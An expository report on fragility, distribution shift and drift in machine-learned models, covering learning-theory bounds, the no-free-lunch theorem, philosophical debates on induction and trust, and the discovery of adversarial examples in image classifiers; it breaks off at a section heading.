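# Fragility and drift in learned pattern recognition, and how far its behaviour can be predicted and controlled

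## What it means for learned pattern recognition to be fragile, to drift and to be predictable

Learned pattern recognition means getting a rule from examples instead of writing it by hand. To make a computer tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, a programmer collects photographs labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs mostly agree with those labels. Programmers use the same method to build image classifiers, many of the scores that banks and hospitals use to rank risks, and language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model's examples are stretches of text, and the right answer is the word that came next.

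People then rely on the function for cases that nobody has labelled. It may be fragile, meaning that a change in the input that should not matter causes a large change in the output. It may also drift, meaning that its accuracy or behaviour changes over time because the world has changed or somebody has changed the system. How far people can predict and control fragility and drift depends on how the function was learned.

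### Fitting, testing and using a model

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace the idea of predicting from patterns in past data to the astronomer Edmund Halley. In 1693 he used records of births and deaths in Breslau to make a table of how many people of each age were alive, and used the table to price life annuities. He could do this without a theory of why people die, but he needed records of past deaths and some confidence that later ones would follow the same pattern.

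Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a machine from 1957, used a simple form of the modern training procedure. It read an image of 20 by 20 points through 400 light sensors, multiplied each reading by a coefficient and added the results. If the sum was positive, it assigned the image to class 1, and otherwise to class −1. When it misclassified a training image, a correction rule changed the coefficients slightly. Today's networks have many layers and far more coefficients, but training still consists of small corrections that reduce the error on examples.

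Let x be an input, y the right answer, f the function, and l(f(x), y) the loss, a number that measures how bad the answer f(x) is when y is right. Training searches for the f with the smallest average loss over the n examples, (1/n) Σ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), which statisticians call the empirical risk. The user cares about the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population of cases, most of which nobody has seen.

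A low training loss does not guarantee a low risk, because a function with enough coefficients can overfit, meaning that it reproduces its training examples, including their accidental features, but does badly on everything else. Engineers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and test the finished function on them. If it gets 90% of these held-out examples right, they expect it to get about 90% right in use. Theorems bound the difference between the two figures.

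A model's score on held-out cases estimates its performance only for the probability distribution those cases were sampled from. This distribution, written P(x, y), specifies how often each combination of input and answer occurs. Hardt and Recht explicitly assume that observations come from a fixed process and that the model is tested on fresh data from the same process. Such data are called "i.i.d.", short for independent and identically distributed. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the condition with repeated rolls of a die, where no roll affects another and each face keeps the same chance throughout. Swapping the die for a loaded one halfway through would change the distribution, and twenty photographs of one cat would not be independent. The paper adds that, in most cases, real-world data do not fully satisfy the condition.

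The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes an engineer who trains a cat detector on many pictures of cats and dogs and builds it into a door that lets only cats in. A customer installs the door, and nobody ever updates the detector. The assumption that new images will resemble the training pictures now has to hold for the light in the customer's garden, the animals on the street, and all the years the door is in use.

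Learning works only if some link holds between past and future cases, so the assumption cannot be dropped without a replacement. Suppose, as the same textbook does, that from tomorrow all cats count as dogs and all dogs as cats. A previously perfect classifier would get every picture wrong, yet nothing in the unlabelled pictures would reveal the change, because the pictures themselves would stay the same. The dispute can only be about which link to assume and how often it holds.

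### How the distribution can change

Any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use is a distribution shift. To sort such differences, one can write the joint distribution in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The middle expression multiplies how common each input is by how likely each answer is given that input. The expression on the right multiplies how common each answer is by how likely each input is given that answer. Each standard type of shift changes one factor and leaves the other factor in the same expression unchanged.

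- **Covariate shift.** P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs meets cartoons of them. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the right answers have not moved; only the inputs have.
- **Label shift.** P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays. Influenza brings the same fever and cough in January as in July, but in January more of the people in the waiting room have it.
- **Concept shift.** P(y|x) changes, in the simplest case with P(x) fixed. The same fizzy drink goes by different names in different parts of the United States, so that the right word for it depends on where the speaker lives.

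Covariate shift causes errors even though the right answer for each input stays the same, because the fitted function approximates P(y|x) well only where examples were plentiful. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that the function's values can be anything in poorly represented regions of the input space.

The three types are idealisations, and writers define them differently. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines concept shift with the inputs held fixed, whereas *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) allows concept shift to alter P(x) as well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts the arrival of a new class as label shift. The types also overlap mathematically, because P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x) by Bayes' rule. A change in how common an illness is will therefore normally change the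 probability that a patient with given symptoms has it. The choice of which factor to treat as fixed depends on a judgement about causes. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends the covariate assumption where x causes y, and the label assumption where y causes x, as diseases cause symptoms.

Two hospitals can differ in any of these ways on the same day, but the distribution at one place can also change over time. Statisticians call such a process non-stationary, while a stationary process keeps the same distribution. Demand in a shop changes with the seasons, so a recommendation system that works all winter can go wrong in spring by still offering Santa hats. Spam is also non-stationary, and it is harder to handle because spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter.

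### The same accuracy, half the reliability

Label shift can cause harm that an accuracy figure does not show at all. For example, suppose a test that flags 90% of positive cases (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of negative ones (its specificity) is applied to 1,000 cases in each of two places.

| | Half of cases positive | A tenth of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positives flagged | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
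| Negatives flagged by mistake | 50 of 500 | 90 of 900 |
| Right answers in all | 900 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 450 of 500, or 90% | 90 of 180, or 50% |

Nobody has touched the test, and its accuracy is the same to the last case. But a doctor who acts on an alarm is right nine times in ten in one place and no more often than a coin in the other. With π for the proportion of positives, the share of alarms that are right is

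sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

and so it depends on π however good the test may be. At a prevalence of one in a hundred it would be about 8%. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* observes that clinicians usually want this figure, the positive predictive value, and not the sensitivity. Accuracy holds steady here only because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal. With a specificity of 80% it would fall from 85% to 81%, a small movement beside what happens to the alarms.

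The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, which is the label-shift assumption applied to medical tests. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* points out that this assumes only disease status affects the test result. If the place with few positive cases also has milder ones, P(x|y) has changed too, and the 50% figure is no longer correct.

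### Four kinds of instability that people run together

A person who asks a chatbot the same question on Monday and Friday and gets different answers may call the system unstable. That word can mean several different things.

Fragility here means sensitivity to small changes in the input. To look for it, an experimenter alters an input in a way that should make no difference, such as adding a little noise to a picture or replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan", an example from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Somebody has to decide which changes should make no difference, since moving a comma is trivial in a greeting but may matter in a contract.

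Failure on data from elsewhere happens when the population changes, for example to other patients, another camera or a different dialect, without any single input being altered. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* distinguishes "local" shifts, which one can produce by transforming individual data points, from "global" shifts, which one cannot easily describe in that way. A classifier that tolerates noise in every photograph might still be useless on cartoons.

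Drift is change over time, so identifying it requires comparing different dates. A frozen function can lose accuracy because the world has changed, and a supplier can also replace or retrain the function even if nothing else has changed. Both count as drift, and an observer cannot tell which has happened from a falling accuracy curve alone. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that if a system keeps learning in use, two copies of the same product can come to behave differently in different surroundings.

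Outputs can also vary between runs of the same system on the same input, even when no time has passed. A plain fitted function does not vary in this way, because f(x) is a single value. Outputs vary when a program draws random numbers to choose its next word, when rounding differs between computations, or when the output depends on an internal state left over from earlier inputs. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes by running each task several times, taking the share p of successes, and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. A task contributes 0 if the system succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so a high score does not imply that the system performs well.

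The user could have checked whether the answers already varied on Monday by asking her question twenty times that day in the same words. If they did, Friday's answer is no evidence of drift.

### Three things one may want to predict

Whether the behaviour of learned pattern recognition can be predicted depends on which aspect of it one wants to predict. Held-out testing exists to estimate average accuracy over many cases, which is a modest target. That average gives no information about which cases will go wrong.

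Knowing when to rely on a system requires predictions about its individual outputs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) imagines six self-driving systems with the same expected performance, 62.5%. The performance of one depends on how winding the road is, that of another on the fog, and that of two more on both. No simple formula in these variables captures the performance of the remaining two. A passenger could use the first car sensibly by avoiding winding roads, but with either of the last two she would have no similar way to tell which trips to avoid.

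The same work defines unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any predictor in a given family can achieve when limited to a given amount of data and computation. Predictability therefore depends on who is predicting and with what resources. For a fully deterministic system, the error can in principle be zero, though finding the perfect predictor may be intractable. When the outcome depends partly on chance, some error remains for every predictor. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is a 70% probability of heads, which still has an expected squared error of 0.21.

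These predictors mostly estimate whether an output will be correct or safe, rather than its exact content. That is often enough, because many people use a language model for text they could not have written themselves and only need to know that it will be sound. A stated confidence can help through calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the observed share of correct answers, and through discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A system that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help users choose which answers to check.

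A system's behaviour is hardest to predict in conditions where it has not been tested. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, numbered 0 and 1, to maximise the average value of an outcome that blood pressure also influences. An observer knows exactly how both treatments turn out in ordinary patients, but two different causal models fit everything she knows, and the system might be using either. Suppose the system must then treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at one level. Under one model, their average outcome is 1/5 with treatment 0 and 4/5 with treatment 1; under the other, it is 4/5 with treatment 0 and 2/5 with treatment 1. The observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose, and more data from ordinary patients would not help. Bellot and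 colleagues call a system weakly predictable under a shift if the observations rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if they rule out all but one.

### Predicting a system and controlling it

Control means keeping a system's behaviour within set limits, through design or later correction. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour at any time, and holds that this requires predictability. A thermostat is a counterexample, because it keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off.

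A thermostat shows that control doesn't require forecasting everything, but it does require some knowledge of what a correction will do. Whoever installs a thermostat predicts that heating will warm the room. They also assume that the thermometer measures the right thing, that the room cools slowly enough for correction to arrive in time, and that being a degree out for ten minutes is harmless. With a learned system, any of these conditions may be missing. The right answer may become known months after the decision, or never, and nobody can correct a payment that has already left the country in the way they can correct a room's temperature.

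Prediction is also possible without control, as when astronomers forecast eclipses. But prediction can help with control, because an operator who can foresee where an unreliable system works may use it only in those conditions, which *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls its validity envelope.

This report examines the assumption that people can predict and control learned systems. It supposes that success on past cases indicates what a system will do next, and that people know enough about the system to keep it within limits. The assumption could hold for average accuracy but not for individual outputs, or hold for both only until conditions change. Mathematical theory bears on it by specifying when test results carry over to new cases. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time, but under conditions the experimenter chooses. Archived data contain changes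 that actually happened, usually with several causes mixed together. A case report shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. Forecasts recorded before the outcome was known test prediction directly, and trials of monitoring and correction test control directly.

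## Theory: when success on test data carries over to new data

Learning theory gives its firmest guarantee for the ordinary held-out test. Suppose an engineer tests a finished classifier on n held-out cases. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far chance can push the measured accuracy from the true accuracy. If the cases are independent, the probability of a gap of ε or more is at most

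2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting this probability to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / (2n)). For 10,000 cases, this is about 1.4 percentage points, so an engineer who measures 90% accuracy can be 95% confident that the true figure lies between 88.6% and 91.4%. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 4.3 points. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.14 points takes a million cases.

The inequality holds for any classifier, so a network with a billion coefficients that nobody understands gets the same margin as a rule of thumb. But the test cases must be independent. If the engineer has 10,000 photographs, twenty of each of 500 cats, and all the pictures of one cat are alike, she really has 500 cases and a margin of 6.1 points. She must also choose the classifier before looking at the test results. If she tries 1,000 classifiers on the same 10,000 independent cases and reports the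 best score, the margin has to hold for all of them at once, and it grows to 2.3 points.

Even a perfect test of this kind estimates only the average error on the distribution that supplied the test cases. If later cases come from a different distribution, Hoeffding's inequality does not bound the error on them.

### A bound for data from a different distribution

To get a limit for that situation, one has to add something about how the old and new data are related. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that a company trains on the mail of its current users and then gives to a new user, whose mail is different. For any filter h in the class of filters under consideration, they prove that

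error on new mail ≤ error on old mail + ½ d + λ

The divergence d compares how often two filters disagree about the old mail with how often they disagree about the new mail. It is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of filters in the class can produce. Disagreement is useful here because one can measure it without knowing which messages are spam.

The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single filter in the class achieves on the two kinds of mail. The filter that achieves it is called the best joint filter. If λ is large, no filter in the class suits both old and new users, and good results on the old mail are no reason to expect good results on the new.

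Suppose the trained filter errs on 5% of the old mail, half the divergence is 10%, and the best joint filter errs on 1% of each kind of mail, so that λ is 2%. The bound is then 5 + 10 + 2 = 17%. When the two filters disagree about an old message, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5 + 1 = 6% of the old mail. On the new mail, that rate can be at most 10 points higher, or 16%. The trained filter is wrong about a new message only if it disagrees with the joint filter or the joint filter is also wrong, which happens for 1% of new messages. Its error on the new mail is therefore at most 16 + 1 = 17%, though the actual error might be as low as 3%.

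An engineer can measure the 5% on her labelled old mail, but not the 2%, because part of it is an error rate on new mail, which nobody can compute without the correct labels for that mail. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that with enough labelled new data to estimate λ accurately, there would be no need to adapt an old classifier. In their own experiments, they assumed λ was negligible and left it out.

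λ can be large even when the divergence is zero, as in the overnight swap of the labels "cat" and "dog", which leaves the pictures unchanged. A classifier that was perfect yesterday has zero error on the old data. But any classifier's answer for a picture is right under one day's labels and wrong under the other's, so its two error rates add up to 100%. λ is therefore 100%, and so is the bound.

The divergence is also harder to estimate than it looks. In principle, one can estimate it from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell old messages from new ones. If the classifier separates them easily, the divergence is large. If it fails, a better classifier might still have succeeded, so the method gives only a lower limit on the divergence, while applying the theorem requires an upper one. Computing an upper limit is intractable for the linear classifiers that Ben-David and colleagues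 used, which weigh and add up features much as the Perceptron did.

A few labelled examples from the new domain can be more useful than many from the old one. Using values close to those in their experiments, Ben-David and colleagues calculate that an engineer with about 3,130 labelled examples from the new domain minimises the bound by training on those alone, even with unlimited labelled data from the old domain.

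### Guarantees for single predictions

Ben-David's bound, like Hoeffding's, concerns average error. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, prove a guarantee for individual outputs that holds under distribution shift. Their learner keeps every function in the chosen class that fits all the training data. If all of these functions give the same answer to a new case, the learner gives that answer with a guarantee, and otherwise it abstains.

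A clinic assumes that an illness is present exactly when a patient's temperature exceeds some unknown threshold. In its records, every patient at 37.2 degrees or below was healthy and every patient at 38.0 or above was ill, so any threshold between those two readings fits the records. A new patient arrives with a temperature of 41 degrees, higher than any in the records. Every threshold that fits the records classes him as ill, so the answer is certain, no matter how much new patients differ from earlier ones. For a patient at 37.6 degrees, some of these thresholds give "ill" and others "healthy", so the learner gives no answer.

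The guarantee holds only if the true rule is in the class. If a reading above 42 usually means a broken thermometer, no single threshold is right, and the learner will certify wrong answers. Balcan and colleagues have a version for classes in which no function is perfect. In that version, the learner certifies an answer when all the low-error functions agree on it, and the answer is correct only if the function of interest is among them. They leave open how to run the procedure efficiently for neural networks.

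Too much flexibility can also prevent the learner from predicting at all. A class that contains every conceivable function is certain to include the true rule. But for any case outside the training data, some functions that fit the data give the output yes and others give no, so the learner must abstain every time. Past examples can support predictions about new cases only if the possible rules are restricted in some way.

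### Wolpert's theorem and what it leaves standing

In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert turned this observation into what is known as the no-free-lunch theorem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains it with the example of a person who eats a bowl of oatmeal on three successive mornings and tries to predict, from the earlier bowls alone, whether each one will be tasty. There are eight possible histories of tasty and bad bowls. A learning algorithm is a rule that gives a prediction for each of the seven records the person might have so far (nothing yet, one tasty bowl, one bad bowl, and so on), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible algorithms.

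Each of the 128 rules predicts perfectly in exactly one of the eight histories, makes one mistake in each of three others, makes two mistakes in each of another three, and is wrong every time in the remaining one. This is because, for any given rule, each pattern of hits and misses corresponds to a single history. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is therefore wrong half the time, so predicting that today will be like yesterday does no better than predicting the opposite.

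Wolpert's result extends this to classification with many features and noisy labels. Every algorithm has the same expected error, one half, on cases outside its training data if one averages uniformly over all possible learning situations. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between models, tests each model on data left out of its training. On Wolpert's reading, choosing the model that does best on those tests has no better formal justification than choosing the one that does worst.

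The weak point is the uniform average. Giving every history the same weight amounts to assuming that after a thousand tasty bowls in a row, the chance of another is still one half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote earlier critics who called this a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". It is unsurprising that all learning methods are equally good there. Wolpert argued that anyone who favours an algorithm must prove that the world suits it, though he did not claim that our world is uniformly random. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must justify the uniform weighting, or putting probabilities on possible worlds at all, and has not done so. The claim of equivalence is therefore itself a rather strange assumption about the world.

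A more modest theorem holds without any averaging. For any algorithm that takes in only data, there is a situation where it does badly and another algorithm does well. For example, if a kitchen alternates between good and bad bowls each day, predicting that today will be like yesterday fails, while predicting the opposite succeeds. So no learning algorithm is universal, and each is biased towards certain kinds of pattern.

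But Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that most standard algorithms take a second input besides the data. This is a model class chosen by the user, such as straight lines or networks of a certain shape. (In the Bayesian version, the second input is a prior, an assignment of probabilities to hypotheses before the data come in.) The user's assumptions about the problem enter through this choice. One can reasonably demand that the algorithm do well relative to the class, and this is provable. Given enough independent examples from one distribution, choosing the function with the smallest training error yields a result close to the best in the class, while choosing the one with the largest training error does not. This is a good reason to prefer the first method, and Wolpert's theorem does not undermine it.

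The reply works, but it only moves the difficulty, because a class may contain no good hypothesis. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that algorithms that take a model as input can be justified relative to that model, but that no model class has an absolute justification. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, argues that always preferring the simplest pattern that fits does not provide one either. If the simplest hypothesis is the one with the shortest description, then the ranking depends on the language of description, and for any finite set of hypotheses one can construct a language that ranks them in any order. Most such languages would be absurd to use, but we judge them absurd from experience with the world, so the preference for simplicity is one more assumption that people bring to the data.

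Wolpert's theorem rules out a proof in advance that training will succeed, but an engineer can still measure whether it has succeeded by testing the classifier on held-out cases. If the world really were random, the classifier would score about 50% on them, and she would see that training had failed. Her measurement applies only to the distribution she tests on, so she again has no guarantee when she uses the classifier elsewhere, or next year.

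### The inference behind every deployment

Somebody has to decide that the conditions of use will be enough like the conditions of the test. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, treat this decision as a second round of learning from experience, which a person adds to the machine's. After the machine has generalised from training cases to test cases, the person generalises from environments where the character of the data stayed the same to environments nobody has seen yet.

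1. A model's test accuracy holds in a new environment only if that environment is sufficiently like the one that supplied the test data.
2. The test cannot establish this likeness, since all its cases come from the old environment.
3. So whoever deploys the model infers the likeness from past experience.
4. Any argument that such inferences are reliable must itself assume that the future will resemble the past in some respect.
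5. So nobody can justify the reliability of a deployed model without arguing in a circle.

Step 1 is too strong. A test that is equally good at flagging positive cases and clearing negative ones keeps its accuracy when positive cases become rarer, although a larger share of its alarms are false. Balcan and colleagues' learner can certify its prediction for a patient unlike any in the records. But both examples depend on something else staying fixed (the test's sensitivity and specificity, or the rule that links temperature to illness), and the person still has to infer that it will. The argument works if "sufficiently like" is replaced by "like in the respects that matter".

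Step 4 is David Hume's problem of induction, and the argument seems to us to prove too much, because it also applies to bridges and bread. Nobody has justified without circularity the belief that steel will keep its strength next year, yet it would be odd to say that bridges rest on what Spelda and Stritecky call a "fragile contract". If there is a special worry about learned models, it must come from how good the particular evidence is that the relevant conditions will persist.

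Sterkenburg and Grünwald take up a suggestion by the philosopher Elliott Sober that Hume confused two claims. Every inference from experience may need some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. For example, an engineer who installs a classifier in a factory needs to assume that the camera and lighting will stay as they are, and she can check them. These local assumptions need support, which itself needs support, so a sceptic can keep asking for more, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. For an engineer, though, it matters that some local assumptions have much better support than others.

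On this reading, Spelda and Stritecky are most persuasive about the two situations that interest them most. In one, researchers cannot check a model's output against the truth, as when they use learned models to reconstruct ancient climates from ice cores and tree rings. In the other, an opponent deliberately changes the data, so past stability is poor evidence of future stability. A related problem arises when people adapt to a model's decisions, because using the model then changes the data.

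A method called invariant risk minimisation tries to guard against changes in the data by training in many environments at once and keeping only the links between input and answer that hold in all of them. Spelda and Stritecky grant that this allows for more variety than ordinary training, but it still assumes that new environments will vary only in the ways the old ones did. If the training photographs show cows on grass, on sand and in barns, the method may learn to ignore the background, but it has no information about kinds of change that the photographs do not include.

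In place of reliability, Spelda and Stritecky propose to justify a choice of method as optimal, using a result by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Suppose m methods make predictions round after round, and after each round the right answer comes out. One can then combine their predictions in a weighted average, giving a method exponentially more weight the better it has done so far. After n rounds, the success rate of the combination falls short of the best single method's by at most

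1.78 √(ln m / n)

For ten methods and 1,000 rounds this is 8.5 percentage points, and for 100,000 rounds it is 0.85. The proof requires losses that lie between 0 and 1 and are convex in the predictions. It needs no assumption about how the data arise, so the result holds even if the data change daily or an adversary chooses them. Adaptive conformal inference, a monitoring method, also relies on feedback rather than a fixed distribution for its long-run guarantee.

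This avoids the circularity, but the guarantee is limited. The combination does nearly as well as the best available method, which may itself be poor. If every method is right half the time, the combination will be right about half the time too. The guarantee also concerns the record so far and depends on feedback, which is missing for ancient climates and may arrive late elsewhere. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge both problems with feedback. Their recommendation to use public leaderboards as the record of success is less convincing, because leaderboards mostly list scores on test sets, and the question was whether such scores carry over to new data. They also note that records of how models performed in actual use are often unavailable.

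### Whether a good record is enough

A different answer to the sceptic is that a user doesn't need to prove reliability from scratch. According to reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if nobody understands the process. For example, people were justified in trusting their eyes before they knew anything about optics.

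Durán and Formanek adapted this theory to computing in *Grounds for trust* (2019). Their subject was computer simulations whose steps no person can follow or survey, a condition they call epistemic opacity. They argue that a simulation can provide knowledge despite its opacity if there are the right grounds for regarding it as reliable, and they set out four sources of such grounds. They expect much of the account to extend to other uses of computers where the right methods are in place. The evidence that counts includes a history of successful use, robustness, and the support of experts in the field. Applied to learned models, the argument is short:

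1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process.
2. Consulting a certain model is a reliable process.
3. So a person who believes the model's outputs is justified.

This somewhat weakens the charge of circularity, because on Goldman's theory it is enough that the process is reliable, even if no one can demonstrate that to a sceptic. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a model wants to know whether step 2 is true, and for that it has to go back to the evidence. Reliabilists do not accept a good test score as sufficient, because what matters is whether the model is reliable where it will be used.

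A harder question is which process to assess. The test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity was right about 90% of cases in a population where a tenth were positive, but only half of its alarms were right. Believing the test is therefore a reliable process in that population, but believing its alarms is not. A doctor who believes an alarm is using both processes. Reliability has to be judged for a specified kind of output in a specified population, and the theory gives no rule for how narrowly to define them.

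### Knowledge and the ease of being wrong

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, accepts that accurate models can justify belief but argues that we should want more from them. He starts with a model that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Its developers had taken images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another. The collections differed in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. The model had learned to use these differences, which seem to be a bad reason for a diagnosis even when the diagnosis is correct.

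Philosophers have long discussed beliefs that are true, or probably true, but fall short of knowledge. Suppose a person looks at a clock that has stopped at 8:14 and believes it is 8:14. By luck she is right, and she had good reason to trust a clock, but she doesn't know the time. Or suppose one company runs 80% of the buses in a city and a bus causes a crash. Blaming that company would be right four times in five, but a court would want evidence about this particular bus. Likewise, if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that always predicts its absence is 98% accurate without using any information about the patient.

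What is missing, on a popular account, is safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong: in situations close to the actual one in which the person holds the same belief, the belief is still true. A minute later the clock would still have read 8:14. Vandenburgh's argument then runs:

1. To trust a model fully is to believe its outputs, and act on them, without further inquiry.
2. It is appropriate to do this only if one knows that the outputs are correct.
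3. Knowledge requires safety.
4. The outputs of an accurate model may be unsafe.
5. So accuracy is not enough for full trust.

The examples make a good case for step 4, and the Covid study provides a check on it. The researchers paired healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, and the model did worse on these images. Vandenburgh is also right that finding an irrelevant feature in a model's reasoning doesn't prove the model unsafe. His example is a tiny program that must report whether x is 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if z exceeds 0.5. The calculation includes the irrelevant y, but the answer is correct for every combination of x and y, so the program is safe.

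Step 2 is easier to dispute. A doctor may order a second test because a model puts the chance of cancer at 30%. She can act on this output without believing that the patient has cancer, but she needs the 30% to be well calibrated. Many sensible uses of models are like this. Vandenburgh allows that people can treat an output as one factor among others, so his conclusion applies to those who treat it as final. They are still a large group, which includes any organisation that lets a model decide automatically.

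The hardest part is defining which situations are close. Vandenburgh shows that closeness can't be measured by the distance between data. If the patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, most pixels would change, even though the situation would be almost the same. The X-ray would be identical if a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's image with an exact copy of a sick patient's, but that situation would be remote. He finds it plausible to count a situation as close if its probability, given the model's output, exceeds some threshold.

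Vandenburgh applies this to a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Its correct diagnoses are safe in a hospital where SARS is very rare. Where SARS is common, all its Covid diagnoses are unsafe, including the correct ones, because any of those patients could easily have had SARS instead. If he is right, a correct diagnosis can become unsafe because other people's illnesses change, even if the model, the patient and the X-ray stay the same. Safety therefore depends on the setting as well as the model, and a hospital that has established it once cannot assume that it will last.

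The threshold causes another problem. Suppose the detector confuses Covid with fifty rare diseases, each of which accounts for 1% of its Covid diagnoses, and the threshold is 2%. No single mistake is probable enough to count as close, so every correct diagnosis counts as safe, even though half of the Covid diagnoses are wrong. If the fifty diseases were grouped together as "something other than Covid", the combined mistake would exceed the threshold and the correct diagnoses would no longer count as safe. Vandenburgh says that a formal account of closeness has yet to be worked out, and this example suggests that it will not be easy. Until then, safety is most useful as a guide to testing, where testers change what should not matter, keep the right answer the same, and check whether the output stays correct.

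### What a loose bound leaves open

A user might conclude from all this that if no useful guarantee is available for a model, the model is likely to fail. That would be a mistake, and the experiments of Ben-David and colleagues show why. They trained linear classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable product reviews on Amazon, with 1,600 labelled reviews for each type of product. A standard bound says how far such a classifier may fall short of the best one in its class:

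4 √[(2d ln(2(m + 1)) + 2 ln(8/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of labelled examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. For these classifiers, d was 1,601. With 1,600 examples and δ = 5%, the expression comes to about 16. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is true of every classifier, even one that gets every review wrong. The expression drops below 1 only with some 730,000 labelled reviews.

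The divergence was little more useful. With clothing reviews as the new domain and book or DVD reviews as the old one, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error of random guessing. The theory still predicted the relationships correctly. More distant product types led to higher errors, and the mixture of old and new training data that minimised an approximation to the bound also gave low test error.

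Bounds are loose because they have to hold for the worst distribution that satisfies their assumptions, and engineers rarely meet that distribution. Muhlstein remarks that large networks often do well on new cases although they have more coefficients than training examples, and that the usual theoretical tools do not explain this. Balcan and colleagues describe two distributions that do not overlap, so the divergence between them is at its maximum and the bound is uninformative. Their learner can still certify some predictions in this case, provided the true rule is in the class of rules it considers.

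An engineer may discover that an assumption behind her test result was false, because the test cases were not independent or the new mail differs from the old. She then loses her reason to expect 90% accuracy, but she can't infer a lower figure such as 60%. Someone has to label new cases and count the model's errors to find out how much accuracy it loses.

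## Experiments that alter the input slightly

An experimenter can look for fragility without labelling new photographs by altering ones whose correct labels she already knows. If a classifier correctly labels a photograph "cat" before the change and labels it "dog" afterwards, the change caused the error, because nothing else differs. She must assume that the change doesn't affect the correct label, but she needs no assumption about where future photographs will come from.

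What the error rate means depends on how she chooses the changes. She can pick them at random, or imitate something natural such as fog. She can also search for the most harmful change within some limit, using the classifier itself as a guide. If S is the set of changes δ that she permits, the random and the searching designs measure different things:

accuracy under random change = P(f(x + δ) = y), for a random δ from S

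robust accuracy = P(f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S)

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if no permitted change makes the classifier mislabel it. A single harmful change among billions is enough to exclude the image, so robust accuracy can be near zero even when random changes hardly reduce accuracy.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

It once seemed safe to assume that a network which recognises a picture will also recognise anything very close to it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this by looking for the smallest change r that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer l:

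minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. Every pixel had to stay between 0 and 1, the two ends of the brightness scale. The search was only approximate, but it found a suitable change for every image tried. AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, labelled the altered pictures "ostrich" after classifying the originals correctly. The changes averaged about 0.65% of the brightness scale and were hard to see even side by side with the original.

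They called such images adversarial examples. To compare them with ordinary noise, they used a small network that read handwritten digits with a test error of 1.54%.

| Change to the digits | Average size per pixel | Digits misread |
|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 0.065 | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 0% |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 4.3% |

Noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable, but about half the answers were still right. Szegedy and colleagues pictured the harmful changes as pockets in the space of images, so small that random sampling almost never lands in one.

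They also found that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on entirely different examples, so an accident of one training run could not explain the errors. Among six digit classifiers, between 2% and 87% of the digits altered to fool one classifier also fooled another, depending on the pair.

### Why small changes can have large effects

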